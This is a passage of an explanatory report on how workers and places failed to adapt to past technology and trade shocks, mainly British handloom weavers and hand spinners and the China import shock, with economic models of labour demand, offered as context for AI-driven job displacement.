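# When workers, towns and societies failed to adapt to new technology, and what this suggests about AI

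## What failing to adapt means and how it is measured

New technology and new competitors usually raise a country's total output, but they have often left particular workers, towns or whole societies worse off for decades. The real wages of Britain's handloom weavers, who made cotton cloth at home, more than halved between 1806 and 1820 while factories were taking up the power loom (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). The American factory regions most exposed to Chinese imports still had depressed employment rates in 2019, nearly a decade after the import surge levelled off (Autor, Dorn and Hanson 2021, *On the Persistence of the China Shock*). American steel towns lost most of their mill work as the industry shrank from over 500,000 production workers in 1958 to 100,000 in 2011 (figures from Bessen 2019, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*).

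Each of these cases involves a shock, meaning a sudden fall in demand for the work of a group or place because of a new technology or competitor. The outcome differs a good deal depending on whom one tracks.

### Workers, places and societies

Workers, the places where they live, and the societies around them can each fail to recover. The workers who matter most here are the incumbents, the people already employed in the trade when the shock arrives. To study places, American researchers mostly use the commuting zone, a group of counties within which people both live and work. A society is a whole country or people, and it can fail by losing political order as well as income.

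A place can adapt better than its workers do. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) linked US census and payroll records from 2000 to 2019 and found that jobs returned after 2010 to places exposed to import competition. Those jobs went mostly to young people and immigrants starting their first American jobs, while the original factory workers fared worse. A town may also empty out while the people who left do well elsewhere.

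A single town can appear to have recovered or declined depending on the measure used. Suppose it has 1,000 adults and 700 jobs, and twenty years later has 1,200 adults and 780 jobs. The number of jobs per 100 original adults has risen from 70 to 78, which looks like a recovery, but the number per 100 current adults has fallen from 70 to 65, which looks like decline. Something close to this happened in the exposed American regions, which is why the 2021 paper reports lasting harm to employment rates and the 2025 paper reports a full recovery in the number of jobs. Neither ratio shows what happened to the original 700 workers, which can only be learned from records on individuals.

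### Against whom, and for how long

In this report, failure to adapt means losses in earnings, jobs or social order that last a decade or more, measured against a comparable group that escaped the shock.

Researchers use a comparison group to separate the effect of a shock from other changes over the same period. Factory employment, for example, was falling across the United States anyway. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimate that Chinese competition lowered the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, about 55 per cent of the actual drop. Attributing the whole drop to imports would have overstated their effect by nearly a factor of two.

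Comparing regions measures only relative loss. If incomes rise by 2 per cent in exposed regions and by 10 per cent elsewhere, the exposed regions have fallen 8 points behind but are no poorer on average in absolute terms. If the shock also hurts the comparison regions, say because laid-off workers move there and push wages down, the gap understates the damage. To estimate the absolute effect, researchers have to add what everyone gained, for example from cheaper goods. The 2021 paper does this with generous estimates of those gains and still finds that a substantial fraction of commuting zones have lower average real incomes than they would otherwise have had.

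These losses are compatible with the small net gain that the same economists estimate for the United States as a whole. Suppose everyone starts with the same income, and a shock takes 40 per cent from one worker in twenty while cheaper goods leave the other nineteen 3 per cent better off. Average income rises by about 0.85 per cent. The winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, but whether they do is a political matter. In the United States, government transfers replaced only a small part of the lost income.

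The ten-year threshold is a convention. A much shorter one would count ordinary recessions and job searches as failures to adapt. A much longer one would leave out losses that last for most of a career. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, cite evidence that people who lose their jobs can have unstable incomes for fifteen to twenty years afterwards.

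Economic historians often look at longer periods, which leads some of them to a milder judgement. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, stress that the mass technological unemployment many feared in the Industrial Revolution never came. Factory wages were rising even as the incomes of cottage workers fell, and the painful part was "by and large a one-generation affair". Yet they also accept that, on many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. The milder and harsher judgements are closer than they seem, because a generation is a short time for an economy but was the rest of a forty-year-old weaver's life.

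### What a machine does to the demand for labour

Economists mostly reason about this with the task framework, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) apply in *Automation and New Tasks*. It treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A cotton firm has to spin, weave, mend its equipment, keep its books and sell its cloth. When weaving by machine becomes cheaper, machines take over the weaving, and the firm needs fewer people to make the same amount of cloth. This is an example of displacement, the loss of a job, or of tasks within it, because a machine or a competitor now does the work.

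But the amount of cloth sold does not stay fixed. The machine lowers costs, and if the price falls too, customers buy more, so the firm may need more menders, clerks and sellers than before. Customers who spend less on cloth also have money left for other things, and other industries hire to supply them. Sometimes employment grows at the next stage of production. When inventors mechanised spinning in the late eighteenth century, cheap yarn led to a boom in handloom weaving.

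A third force is the arrival of new tasks, meaning work that a technology creates and that still needs people. Mokyr and colleagues mention the mechanics, supervisors and accountants of the early factories, and later the telegraph operators. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds app developers, data scientists and drone pilots. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and workers' share of income, whereas cheaper production raises the demand for labour only sometimes and does not reverse the fall in workers' share that automation causes.

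So the outcome depends on a balance that shifts over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer from industry data that American employment grew more slowly over the three decades before 2019 because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks arrived more slowly and productivity growth was weaker. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new tasks were not central to British industrialisation until the railway age began in the 1830s, and were not widespread until after about 1850, which was too late for someone whose wages collapsed in the 1810s. The framework also describes total demand for labour, so it does not show whether the new tasks go to the people who lost the old ones.

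### Why output per worker can rise while pay falls

Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. But how much an employer will pay for one more worker depends on the marginal product, which is the extra output that worker would add. In a factory so automated that a single attendant runs it, output per worker is enormous, but a second attendant would add almost nothing.

In many textbook models, output per worker and wages move together. They move in exact proportion in the Cobb-Douglas economy, where workers always receive a fixed share of output. They also move together when production has constant returns to scale and firms can get as much capital as they want at the same price. Outside such cases they may not, and automation weakens the link because it shrinks workers' share of output. If output per worker rises from 100 to 120 while labour's share falls from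 65 to 50 per cent, the wage falls from 65 to 60.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, came to share a version of this worry late in life. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* retracting much of that view. Scholars disagree about how much he retracted. Mokyr and colleagues read him as describing a rather special case, with labour demand still rising in the long run.

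### When cheaper goods mean more jobs

Whether lower costs bring enough new sales to save jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. In Bessen's model, if a machine halves the labour needed per unit and the price halves with it, sales grow by a factor of 2^e. Because each unit takes half the labour, employment changes by a factor of 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e−1).

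If e is 1.5, that comes to about 1.41, so an industry with 10,000 workers grows to about 14,100. If e is 0.5, it comes to about 0.71, and the same industry shrinks to about 7,100. If e is 1, the number of workers stays the same.

The rule rests on several assumptions:

- Competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on, so that price equals the wage divided by output per worker.
- Wages and customers' incomes stay constant, and there is no foreign trade.
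- The elasticity stays the same over the whole price fall.
- People remain necessary. If the machine does all the work, extra sales create no jobs at all.

The result depends heavily on the pricing assumption. If e is still 1.5 but firms keep part of the saving, so that the price falls by only a quarter, sales rise by about 54 per cent. Because each unit still takes half as much labour as before the machine, employment falls to about 0.77 of its old level.

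Elasticities also change as a product gets cheaper. By Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, the elasticity for cotton cloth in the United States fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. When cloth was expensive, most people owned little of it and bought much more when the price fell. By the late twentieth century almost nobody was short of cloth. Under the formula, halving the labour per yard would have more than doubled cotton employment in 1810 and nearly halved it in 1995. The nineteenth-century record fits the early estimate. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew.

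As for whether people remain necessary, Bessen found that only one of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. This is good evidence about sixty years of partial automation, but it doesn't show what would happen if machines took over whole jobs, so Bessen limited his own forecast to ten or twenty years.

All of this concerns the industry as a whole. An industry can add jobs while its existing workers are ruined, if the new jobs are in different workplaces, require different skills and go to different people.

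### Imports as evidence about machines

Much of the best modern evidence on lasting job loss comes from trade with China. It is useful for studying technology because a cheaper factory in Guangdong and a cheaper machine in the next county affect a furniture worker in North Carolina in much the same way. Both suddenly let customers get the work for less without that worker. In either case, the worker has to look for another job, with skills that may or may not carry over, in a town with less money. The effects of imports are also easier to isolate. Firms choose where to install machines, so a town's machines may reflect its high wages or labour disputes, and it is hard to tell causes from consequences. China's export boom came from reforms in China, and the American towns it hit had done nothing to cause it.

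Import competition and automation affect employers differently. A firm that buys a machine has lower costs, and may expand and hire. A firm undercut by imports loses customers, which puts everyone's job at risk, including those of managers and engineers. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2015) compares the two across 722 commuting zones between 1980 and 2007. Places exposed to Chinese imports lost employment overall, and their manufacturing sectors lost jobs in every broad occupational group. Places that had specialised in the routine tasks most open to computerisation lost clerical and production jobs, but gained enough others to leave total employment roughly unchanged. Import studies therefore probably overstate how many jobs a typical machine removes from a place, but they are a better guide to what happens to people after they lose their jobs.

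Who owns the machine matters here. Handloom weavers mostly worked at home, and the power looms belonged to factories that competed with them. The power loom therefore affected weavers much as imported cloth would have, and none of the factory owners' gains reached them.

### The trouble with famous failures

Handloom weavers and steel towns are famous because things went badly for them. Trades that adapted to a machine with little trouble left fewer petitions and riots for historians to write about. A study of only the disasters will find that they have plenty in common, but most of it will prove nothing about why they happened. For example, if nine in ten of the trades that collapsed had no union, that would not point to a cause if nine in ten of the trades that recovered had no union either.

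The remedy is to look for cases where a similar shock had a different result. According to the literature that Autor and colleagues review in the 2025 chapter, Chinese imports rose sharply in several rich countries, but their effects on jobs differed. Germany and Switzerland, which were selling far more to China at the same time, lost fewer factory jobs to these imports than the United States and Britain did. In Japan, the exposed local labour markets gained jobs. Exposure to China alone therefore cannot have decided the outcome.

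Successes can mislead just as easily. English cotton workers stopped attacking spinning machines after riots in 1779. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought this was because expanding trade soon absorbed the labour the machines had released, much of it into weaving. (They were judging the trade as a whole, not tracing individual spinners.) They added that many economists of the day concluded from this one example that machinery would be painless everywhere. Ricardo probably formed his early optimism in those same years, when weaving was still booming.

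## Handloom weavers: why pay collapsed while people stayed in the trade

Cheap yarn from the new spinning mills gave the handloom weavers their best years. Britain had about 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780, 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. Their pay rose too. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) argues that this brought the power loom into use, because weavers had become so expensive that even a slow, crude machine was worth buying.

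Around 1770 a cotton weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Allen (2017), in a revision of *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned on average 93 per cent more than that, which works out at about a third above the labourer. In the best years they did much better. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives a peak of 276 pence a week in 1805, against 75 pence in 1770. (Twelve pence made a shilling, and 240 made a pound.)

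### How the price of cloth set a weaver's pay

Weavers worked on contract. A merchant called the manufacturer supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid by the piece. The weaver's pay was therefore whatever remained of the selling price after the other costs, and Allen calculates it that way:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

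Allen's main example is printer's cloth, a standard medium-grade cotton that came in 29-yard pieces. Each piece took 87,696 picks, or passes of the shuttle that carries the crosswise thread. A good weaver made about 100 picks a minute while the loom was running, but spent about 35 per cent of working time setting up and mending broken threads. That averages 65 picks a minute, or about 2.1 pieces in a week, which Allen puts at 47.5 hours.

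Between 1800 and 1814 a piece sold for 279 pence on average. Allen calculates that it would have sold for 249 pence if weavers had earned only a labourer's wage. At 2.1 pieces a week, the 30 pence difference meant that weavers earned about 63 pence a week more than labourers, and this was the premium they stood to lose.

A small fall in the price of cloth could wipe out the weaver's pay. Yarn accounted for about 189 of the 279 pence the cloth sold for, which left about 90 for the manufacturer and the weaver together. An 11 per cent fall in the price of cloth took a third of that, and if the manufacturer's costs did not change, the weaver bore the whole loss. A fall caused by cheaper yarn did not hurt the weaver, because costs fell along with the price. But when cloth became cheaper because more people or more machines were weaving it, the difference came out of the weaver's pay.

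### Why a slow machine was worth using

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on the idea but never made a profit from it. William Horrocks of Stockport had more success with a loom he patented in 1802, but it averaged only 35 picks a minute, barely half the speed of a good hand weaver.

Several things made up for this. Mill owners could run the loom for twelve to fourteen hours a day, and they staffed it with women, who earned less than hand weavers. The dressing machine, invented in the same years, stiffened the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went on the loom. This spared the weaver a long interruption, so one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms.

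Allen estimates how fast a power loom had to run to be profitable by reconstructing the accounts of a model mill with 100 looms and a ten-horsepower steam engine. With a dressing machine, and with cloth at the high prices of 1800 to 1814, the looms had to run at 36 to 38 picks a minute to earn the 10 to 15 per cent return that investors of the time expected. Horrocks's loom ran at 35 when it went into commercial use, which is close to the model's estimate.

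Allen then repeats the calculation assuming that the boom never happened and weavers earned a labourer's wage. Cloth would have been cheaper, and the loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to be profitable. In the revised paper he compares costs per piece instead, uses prices up to 1817 and assumes a lower pre-boom wage. The thresholds become 33 picks a minute with the boom and about 70 without it. In both versions, a loom that was just profitable around 1803 would have had to be about twice as fast without the boom, and Allen estimates that power looms reached that speed only around 1822.

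Allen's calculation supports the claim that high pay brought the power loom into use sooner, perhaps by two decades. It does not support his stronger conclusion that without the boom the loom might never have been invented, since nobody would have paid for the extra development. Cartwright spent much of his fortune on the loom in the late 1780s, when by Allen's own figures weavers earned about as much as labourers, so at least one inventor did not wait for high pay.

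Allen also draws evidence from the linen industry in Ulster, in the north of Ireland. Power looms built for cotton could weave linen with small changes, such as an extra roller to reduce the strain on the yarn. Yet in the 1840s, when power looms were replacing the last of Britain's cotton hand weavers, Irish weavers still made linen by hand. Ulster had the same government as Britain and easy access to the same machines, but its wages were much lower. Then the Famine of the 1840s killed or drove out a large part of the Irish population. Wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to install power looms. William Charley, who wrote about the linen trade in 1862, also attributed the delay to low wages, saying that nobody had expected a power loom to work much cheaper than a man at a shilling a day.

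The comparison is suggestive, but the Famine was not the only change. The best power looms went from about 130 picks a minute in 1842 to 200 by 1860, which would have made them more attractive at any wage. Allen also notes the historian James's argument that adoption in Ulster was slow even once it began, because linen looms needed further technical work. A shilling a day is about 72 pence for a six-day week, roughly what a Lancashire cotton weaver earned in 1830. Power looms still replaced the Lancashire weavers over the following twenty years. Cheap labour probably delayed the power loom in Ulster, but the difficulty of weaving linen by machine must have delayed it too.

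### Pay fell before the machines were numerous

Figures for weavers' pay usually come from a yearly series for the cotton industry that the statistician George Henry Wood assembled in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce his figures. A hand weaver earned 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Factory workers in cotton earned about 120 pence a week throughout the first half of that period.

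| Year | Hand weavers | Weavers in power-loom factories | Power looms | Hand weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | no figure | 240 pence |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | no figure |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 | 99 pence |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | no figure | 75 pence (1830) |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | about 100,000 | no figure |

Weavers' pay also fell relative to food prices. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The committee was responding to weavers' complaints, which gave its witnesses a reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson find the same pattern in reports by people with no sympathy for the weavers.

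Household accounts show that a family of six near Colne in Lancashire could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 and 12 shillings in 1833. Loom repairs, rent and similar costs took about 5 shillings in 1814 and still took about 4 in 1833, so the sum left for food and clothing fell from about 47 shillings to less than 8.

Wood had doubts about how high his series started. *Working-class "Progress" in Lancashire*, an article in a socialist journal, quotes his remark that it would take "very sound evidence" to show that cotton wages in 1806 were as high as in 1890. But he did find weekly earnings of 21 and 22 shillings (more than 240 pence) at Bolton in 1806. A series that begins near a peak makes any fall look steep, but this fall took money pay back to its 1770 level, and food cost more by then.

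The timing suggests that the power loom was not the only cause of the fall in weavers' pay. Pay fell by 165 pence a week between 1806 and 1830, and 141 pence of that fall had happened by 1820, when the country had only 14,150 power looms. At the speeds Allen gives, and assuming a six-day week, each power loom did the work of about 1.5 to 1.75 hand weavers. Together they did the work of perhaps 22,000 to 25,000 people, a tenth of the hand-weaving workforce. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of hand weavers rose by 56,000, so new weavers added more than twice as much capacity as the machines did.

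Pay also fell for cloth that the early power looms did not make. Rates for weaving muslin, a light fabric, were falling in Bolton soon after 1800, but the first power looms wove coarse calico, and by 1820 they had reached only medium grades.

Allen dates the collapse in pay later than Wood does. His calculated earnings stay high until about 1817 and collapse in the 1820s, when mill owners were buying power looms by the tens of thousands. If he is right, the power loom was more to blame. In the Colne accounts the fall comes between the two, with family earnings dropping by a third in 1815 alone, as the wars with France ended. Crowding and the end of the war boom probably caused most of the early fall in pay, and the power loom then made recovery impossible. Power looms made about 5 per cent of British cotton cloth in 1815 and 95 per cent in 1845.

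### Why they did not leave

Until about 1815, it made sense for an individual weaver to stay in the trade. Hand weavers' pay had been falling for years, but they still earned more than factory workers. After that, mill jobs paid better, by about 25 pence a week in 1820. The puzzle of why weavers stayed is therefore mainly about the years from 1815 to the mid-1830s.

The historian David Landes attributed the trade's slow decline to "the obstinacy and tenacity of men" who would not trade independence for the better-paid discipline of the factory sheds. In *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, William Cunningham wrote that the weaver "clung to his liberty" and did not want other work even when he earned little. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, described families who worked together, talked and sang at the loom, and ate when they chose. A weaver who entered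 a mill became a "hand", and many people associated the early factories with pauper children.

This was surely part of it, but factory work was also less attractive than its wages suggest. *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living* (Brown, 1990) uses earnings data from 1835 to estimate how much extra pay power-loom weavers needed to put up with high rents and poor sanitation in towns, and finds that the amount was substantial. Some of the apparent premium for factory work was therefore compensation for living in a factory town. A weaver who turned down factory work may have been attached to independence, or may have calculated that moving would bring little gain.

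The historian Duncan Bythell stressed that weavers had few other jobs to go to. Spinning had already gone into the mills, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming. He thought few weavers could leave the trade before the 1820s, when mills in the cotton districts began hiring on a large scale. The figures for 1820 support his view, since even if hand weavers had filled every power-loom job in the country, more than nine in ten of them would still have been at the handloom.

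His explanation works less well for the years that followed. Between 1820 and 1833 the mills added about 64,000 weaving jobs, while the number of hand weavers fell by only 27,000. (These estimates are rough, and the one for factory weavers triples from 15,000 in 1823 to 45,000 in 1824.) Departing hand weavers could therefore have filled at most a minority of the new jobs, unless newcomers were replacing those who left. Early mill owners mostly hired women and children, so many of the jobs were not open to a man of forty.

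Better-paid work also existed outside cotton. A builder's labourer earned about 27 pence a day in the 1820s, so three days on a building site paid more than a hand weaver made in a week in 1830. By the middle of the century, according to Allen, building labourers were earning three to four times as much as hand weavers. If weavers could easily have taken those jobs, a gap of that size should have emptied the trade. Probably the building trade could hire only some of them, and some were too old or too weak for the work.

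Age seems to have decided who left. W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner who reported to Parliament in 1840, believed that the young men were either earning better wages or abandoning the trade. He most pitied the old weavers with failing sight who had stayed in hope of better times and now could not leave. The number of hand weavers fell from 213,000 in 1833 to 135,000 in 1839 and 40,000 in 1850. If Hickson was right, much of that decline came from young people leaving or never starting, and from old weavers dying.

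The trade became so crowded partly because weaving was quick to learn and needed little equipment. Cunningham reports that record rates drew so many farm labourers to the loom that farmers had to raise wages to keep their men. This is hard to reconcile with Allen's description of the weavers' premium as a return on a scarce skill. If newcomers could learn the work quickly, the premium could last only while demand for cloth grew faster than the number of weavers, and it lasted about twenty years. Easy entry also meant that weavers had little to offer other employers, because many people had the skill and it had no use outside the trade.

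Another explanation is Irish migration, since migrants could take up the loom as easily as English farm labourers. Wood's counts do not separate weavers by origin, so they cannot show how many were Irish, but they do limit how much migration can explain. Crafts puts British population growth at 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820. At that rate, the number of weavers would have grown by about 31,000 between 1806 and 1820, more than half of the actual increase. Irish weavers could account for some of the rest, alongside farm workers and former spinners. Famine refugees came too late to matter, since only 53,000 hand weavers were left by 1847.

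Finally, weavers responded to lower rates by working more, which made sense for each household but hurt weavers as a group. Accounts of the good years describe a four-day week, but by the 1830s people spoke of working fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week. Six fourteen-hour days is about 77 per cent more time at the loom than Allen's 47.5-hour week. If those hours were typical, pay per hour fell by more than four fifths as weekly pay fell from 240 to 75 pence. Records from near Oldham, which avoid the problem of changing hours by holding the week at 63 hours, show weekly pay falling from 165 pence in 1814 to 54 pence in 1833.

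The extra hours produced more cloth, which pushed the price down further. If 240,000 weavers each worked a tenth longer, they added as much capacity as 24,000 new weavers, or about as much as all the power looms in Britain in 1820 combined.

Low pay also kept handlooms in use. In 1839 an official investigator, Mr Symons, observed that many fabrics were still woven by hand only because wages were so exceedingly low. Historians dispute how long the handloom stayed competitive. G. N. von Tunzelmann calculated that hand weaving could still match the power loom in the mid-1830s for one kind of cloth. John Lyons replied that this assumed one power loom per weaver when the normal number was two, and Allen sides with Lyons. Either way, the fall in weavers' pay slowed the spread of a machine whose arrival their earlier high pay had hastened. Their willingness to work for less kept the trade going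 for perhaps another ten or fifteen years, during which they lived in poverty.

### The Engels' pause

The weavers would have had better outside options if wages in general had been rising, but economic historians have long disputed whether they were. Friedrich Engels, who described the slums of Manchester in the 1840s, believed that industrialists were growing rich while workers gained nothing. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the decades when output per worker rose but average real wages barely did. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and real wages by 12 per cent. Real wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830, the core of the pause. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

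Allen attributes this to a shortage of capital. Better techniques let each worker produce more, but only with more machinery, buildings and housing, and in his model it was hard to substitute labour for these. Capital was therefore scarce, and profits rose. Workers' household budgets show almost no saving, so the money for investment came from capitalists and landowners, and accumulation took decades. Once capital had caught up, around the middle of the century, wages began to rise with output. Allen fitted the model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the pause in wage growth.

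Crafts accepts the money wages that Allen used but disputes much of what Allen concluded from them. Using newer estimates of national output, he finds a smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose by 16 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. By 1840, they had risen by 44 and 27 per cent since 1770.

His more important point concerns which prices to use. Measuring how well workers lived means dividing their wages by the cost of what they bought, mainly food and rent. Measuring their share of output means dividing wages by the price of what they produced, which included cotton goods that were getting cheaper fast. By this second measure, real wages rose by 40 per cent between 1770 and 1840, almost as much as output per worker. Crafts puts labour's share of national income at 61 per cent in 1770. With 1770 as 100, wages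 stood at 139.8 and output per worker at 143.9 in 1840, which gives a labour share of about 59 per cent. Using the cost of living instead would give about 54 per cent, a much larger fall.

On this evidence there was no large shift from labour to capital. Profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent. Crafts thinks that if the term "Engels' pause" fits any period, it is the late eighteenth century, when labour's share dipped from 61 to 56 per cent. The real disappointment, in his view, was slow national productivity growth. As late as 1830, steam engines were adding almost nothing to it.

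Others have proposed different wages or different causes:

- Gregory Clark, an economic historian, estimates that real earnings rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Much of the disagreement with Allen comes down to bread. Clark inferred its price from the price of wheat, because he suspected that loaves were getting worse. Allen used actual prices for a loaf whose quality the law defined, and Acemoglu and Johnson find his case more convincing.
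- Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, looked at workers on yearly contracts, which avoids having to guess how many days a labourer worked. They find that estimates from day wages understate incomes in the Industrial Revolution. Their figure for the same sixty years is 35 per cent.
- Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, accept that real wages stagnated, in the eighteenth century as well as the early nineteenth, and attribute it to rapid population growth.
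- The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) puts the blame on dear food, which it traces to war and to tariffs on imported grain.

Population growth and expensive food would have held down living standards with or without machines, so even if the pause happened as Allen describes, it is weak evidence about how machines affect average wages. But it does bear on the weavers' choices, because on Allen's price index, which seems the better supported, ordinary pay was hardly rising anywhere a weaver might have looked for other work between 1800 and 1830.

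Nobody in this debate disputes that the weavers were ruined. Crafts, who rejects the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for traumatic labour-saving technology, still calls mechanisation's effect on some workers "devastating" and names the weavers as the most notorious example. The Economist points out that unemployment generally stayed modest and that the number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. This is compatible with the weavers' ruin, because a weaver who worked fourteen hours a day for a third of his former pay was still in work.

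## Hand spinners and Indian weavers: when the new jobs went to other people

The handloom weavers kept their work but lost much of their pay. The women who spun yarn at home lost their work, most of them while weaving was still booming. Spinning machines created jobs in the mills and at the handlooms that used the cheap yarn. But the women who lost work lived in villages all over Britain, while the new jobs were in a few northern districts and went largely to men and teenagers. When British yarn and cloth reached India, the people who lost out were there and those who gained were in Britain.

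### What spinning was worth

Spinning yarn by hand was so slow that it could take ten spinners to supply one weaver, according to Burnette, an economic historian of women's work, and men did not spin. Like weavers, spinners worked on contract for a merchant, often called a yarn master, who paid them by the pound to spin wool, flax or cotton. Women fitted the work around the harvest and did most of it in winter, when there was little other farm work.

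No census counted the hand spinners, so historians estimate their number from the amount of yarn Britain needed and how much one woman could spin. The historian Craig Muldrew put it at more than a million women and children by 1750. A 2019 history blog post, Many Headed Monster's *Alice Clark 100 Reading Group*, gives his figure for later in the century as nearly three quarters of all women over fourteen. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* gives a more cautious estimate of 700,000 around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. Even on the lower figure, spinning was probably the largest employment outside farming.

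The cash book of Thomas Griggs, an Essex cloth manufacturer, shows that a hand spinner named Widow Watson brought him 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks in 1758 and 1759, usually a pound at a time. Another of his books shows that he paid just over 7 pence a pound. At that rate she earned about 14 pence a week, when a male day labourer earned about 11 pence a day.

### Were spinners expensive?

Allen explains the invention of spinning machines the same way he explains the power loom. In his account, the wool trade grew until spinners were scarce, their wages jumped at the end of the seventeenth century, and the jenny and the water frame, two early spinning machines, became worth developing. In his data, a spinner's daily earnings rose from about 2 pence in 1589 to 8 pence in 1750 and 12 pence in the early 1770s.

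Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, use about 2,500 wage observations, most of them from the account books of merchants, workhouses and charities. Most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day. Older, higher estimates came from travellers and pamphleteers, who often quoted what a "brisk" girl could make. For the same year, fibre and type of worker, wages in the account books were about a third lower than in those writings. Even good spinners rarely spun 4 pounds in a week in the surviving records, though historians had assumed that a woman could spin a pound a day.

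Allen replied in *Spinning their wheels* (2018) that nobody knows how many hours of work these payments covered, so they cannot show whether spinning was expensive by the hour. He added that the output records came mainly from schools and charities, which took in unproductive people. His point about hours is fair for daily wages. It matters much less for the price per pound of yarn, which Humphries and Schneider examined next in *Losing the Thread*, because a merchant who paid by the pound paid the same however long the work took. If expensive labour prompted the invention of the machines, that price should have risen before the jenny appeared in 1764, but they found no such rise in 2,187 recorded rates. They also noticed that Allen had dropped the 12-pence figure, without which his own series is flat from 1750 to 1779.

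Their evidence is also thin for the 1760s, since the first dataset held only 26 wages for that decade, against 703 for the 1750s. Still, Allen's argument depends on a boom that nobody has found in the account books.

Employers' power over pay may explain why it was so low while demand for yarn kept growing. Griggs had some 400 workers spread over 22 parishes, and a master short of yarn could send wool to the next village instead of raising pay. Suffolk yarn makers also met once a year to set the rate.

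The dispute over spinners' wages affects explanations of why spinning was mechanised. On Allen's account, machines replaced spinners just as their labour became valuable. Humphries and Schneider suggest instead that inventors wanted faster work, more even yarn and a way to make more use of the cheap labour of women and children. If they are right, low wages did not protect spinners from being replaced. The dispute also affects estimates of how much families lost. If a labourer earned 11 pence a day and his wife spun full time, she brought in 42 per cent of their joint earnings at 8 pence a day, but a quarter at the 3.7 pence that Humphries and Schneider find for the 1750s. Muldrew's own estimate, which includes children's earnings, was that spinning often supplied more than a third of a poor family's income.

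### How factory yarn ended it

The jenny let one worker turn many spindles by hand. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, spun continuously by water power, and Samuel Crompton's mule, ready by 1780, combined features of both and made much finer yarn. By Schneider's figures, output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Mechanization came first to cotton spinning, then to wool and flax.

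Factory spinners earned perhaps twice the hand rate in the 1790s, but the jobs were few and far away. Humphries and Schneider's 2018 article *Stranded spinsters* describes how the work moved from cottages everywhere to remote river valleys, and then to steam-powered towns. Because the early mills had little work for men, a farm labourer's family could seldom move together. Many mill owners took orphans from the workhouses instead. By 1851 the factory jobs that had replaced hand spinning employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and men and boys held more than half of them.

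Schneider traces the result through surveys. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found spinning in more than half the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief received answers from 1,563 parishes. Fourteen per cent reported no work for women, and 34 per cent reported little or irregular work. Of the places that appear in both sources, only one was short of women's work in Young's day. By 1834 half were, and none still reported spinning.

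Machines were not the only cause. Farms were also hiring fewer women, partly because harvesters were switching from the sickle, which women often used, to the heavier scythe. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. The timing is less certain. Schneider's working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the first effects to the 1780s, but Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor found only a handful of places short of work. Eden's survey covered fewer places than Young's, and in many of them wool and flax spinning probably lasted longer than cotton spinning.

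In a few districts women found another cottage trade. Lacemakers in Bedford could earn 6 shillings a week in the late eighteenth century, and straw plaiters, who braided straw for hats, could earn 4 to 6 shillings around 1800. Then a lace machine invented in 1809 undercut the lacemakers, and freer trade with the Continent in the 1820s hurt the plaiters.

### Why the better jobs went to men

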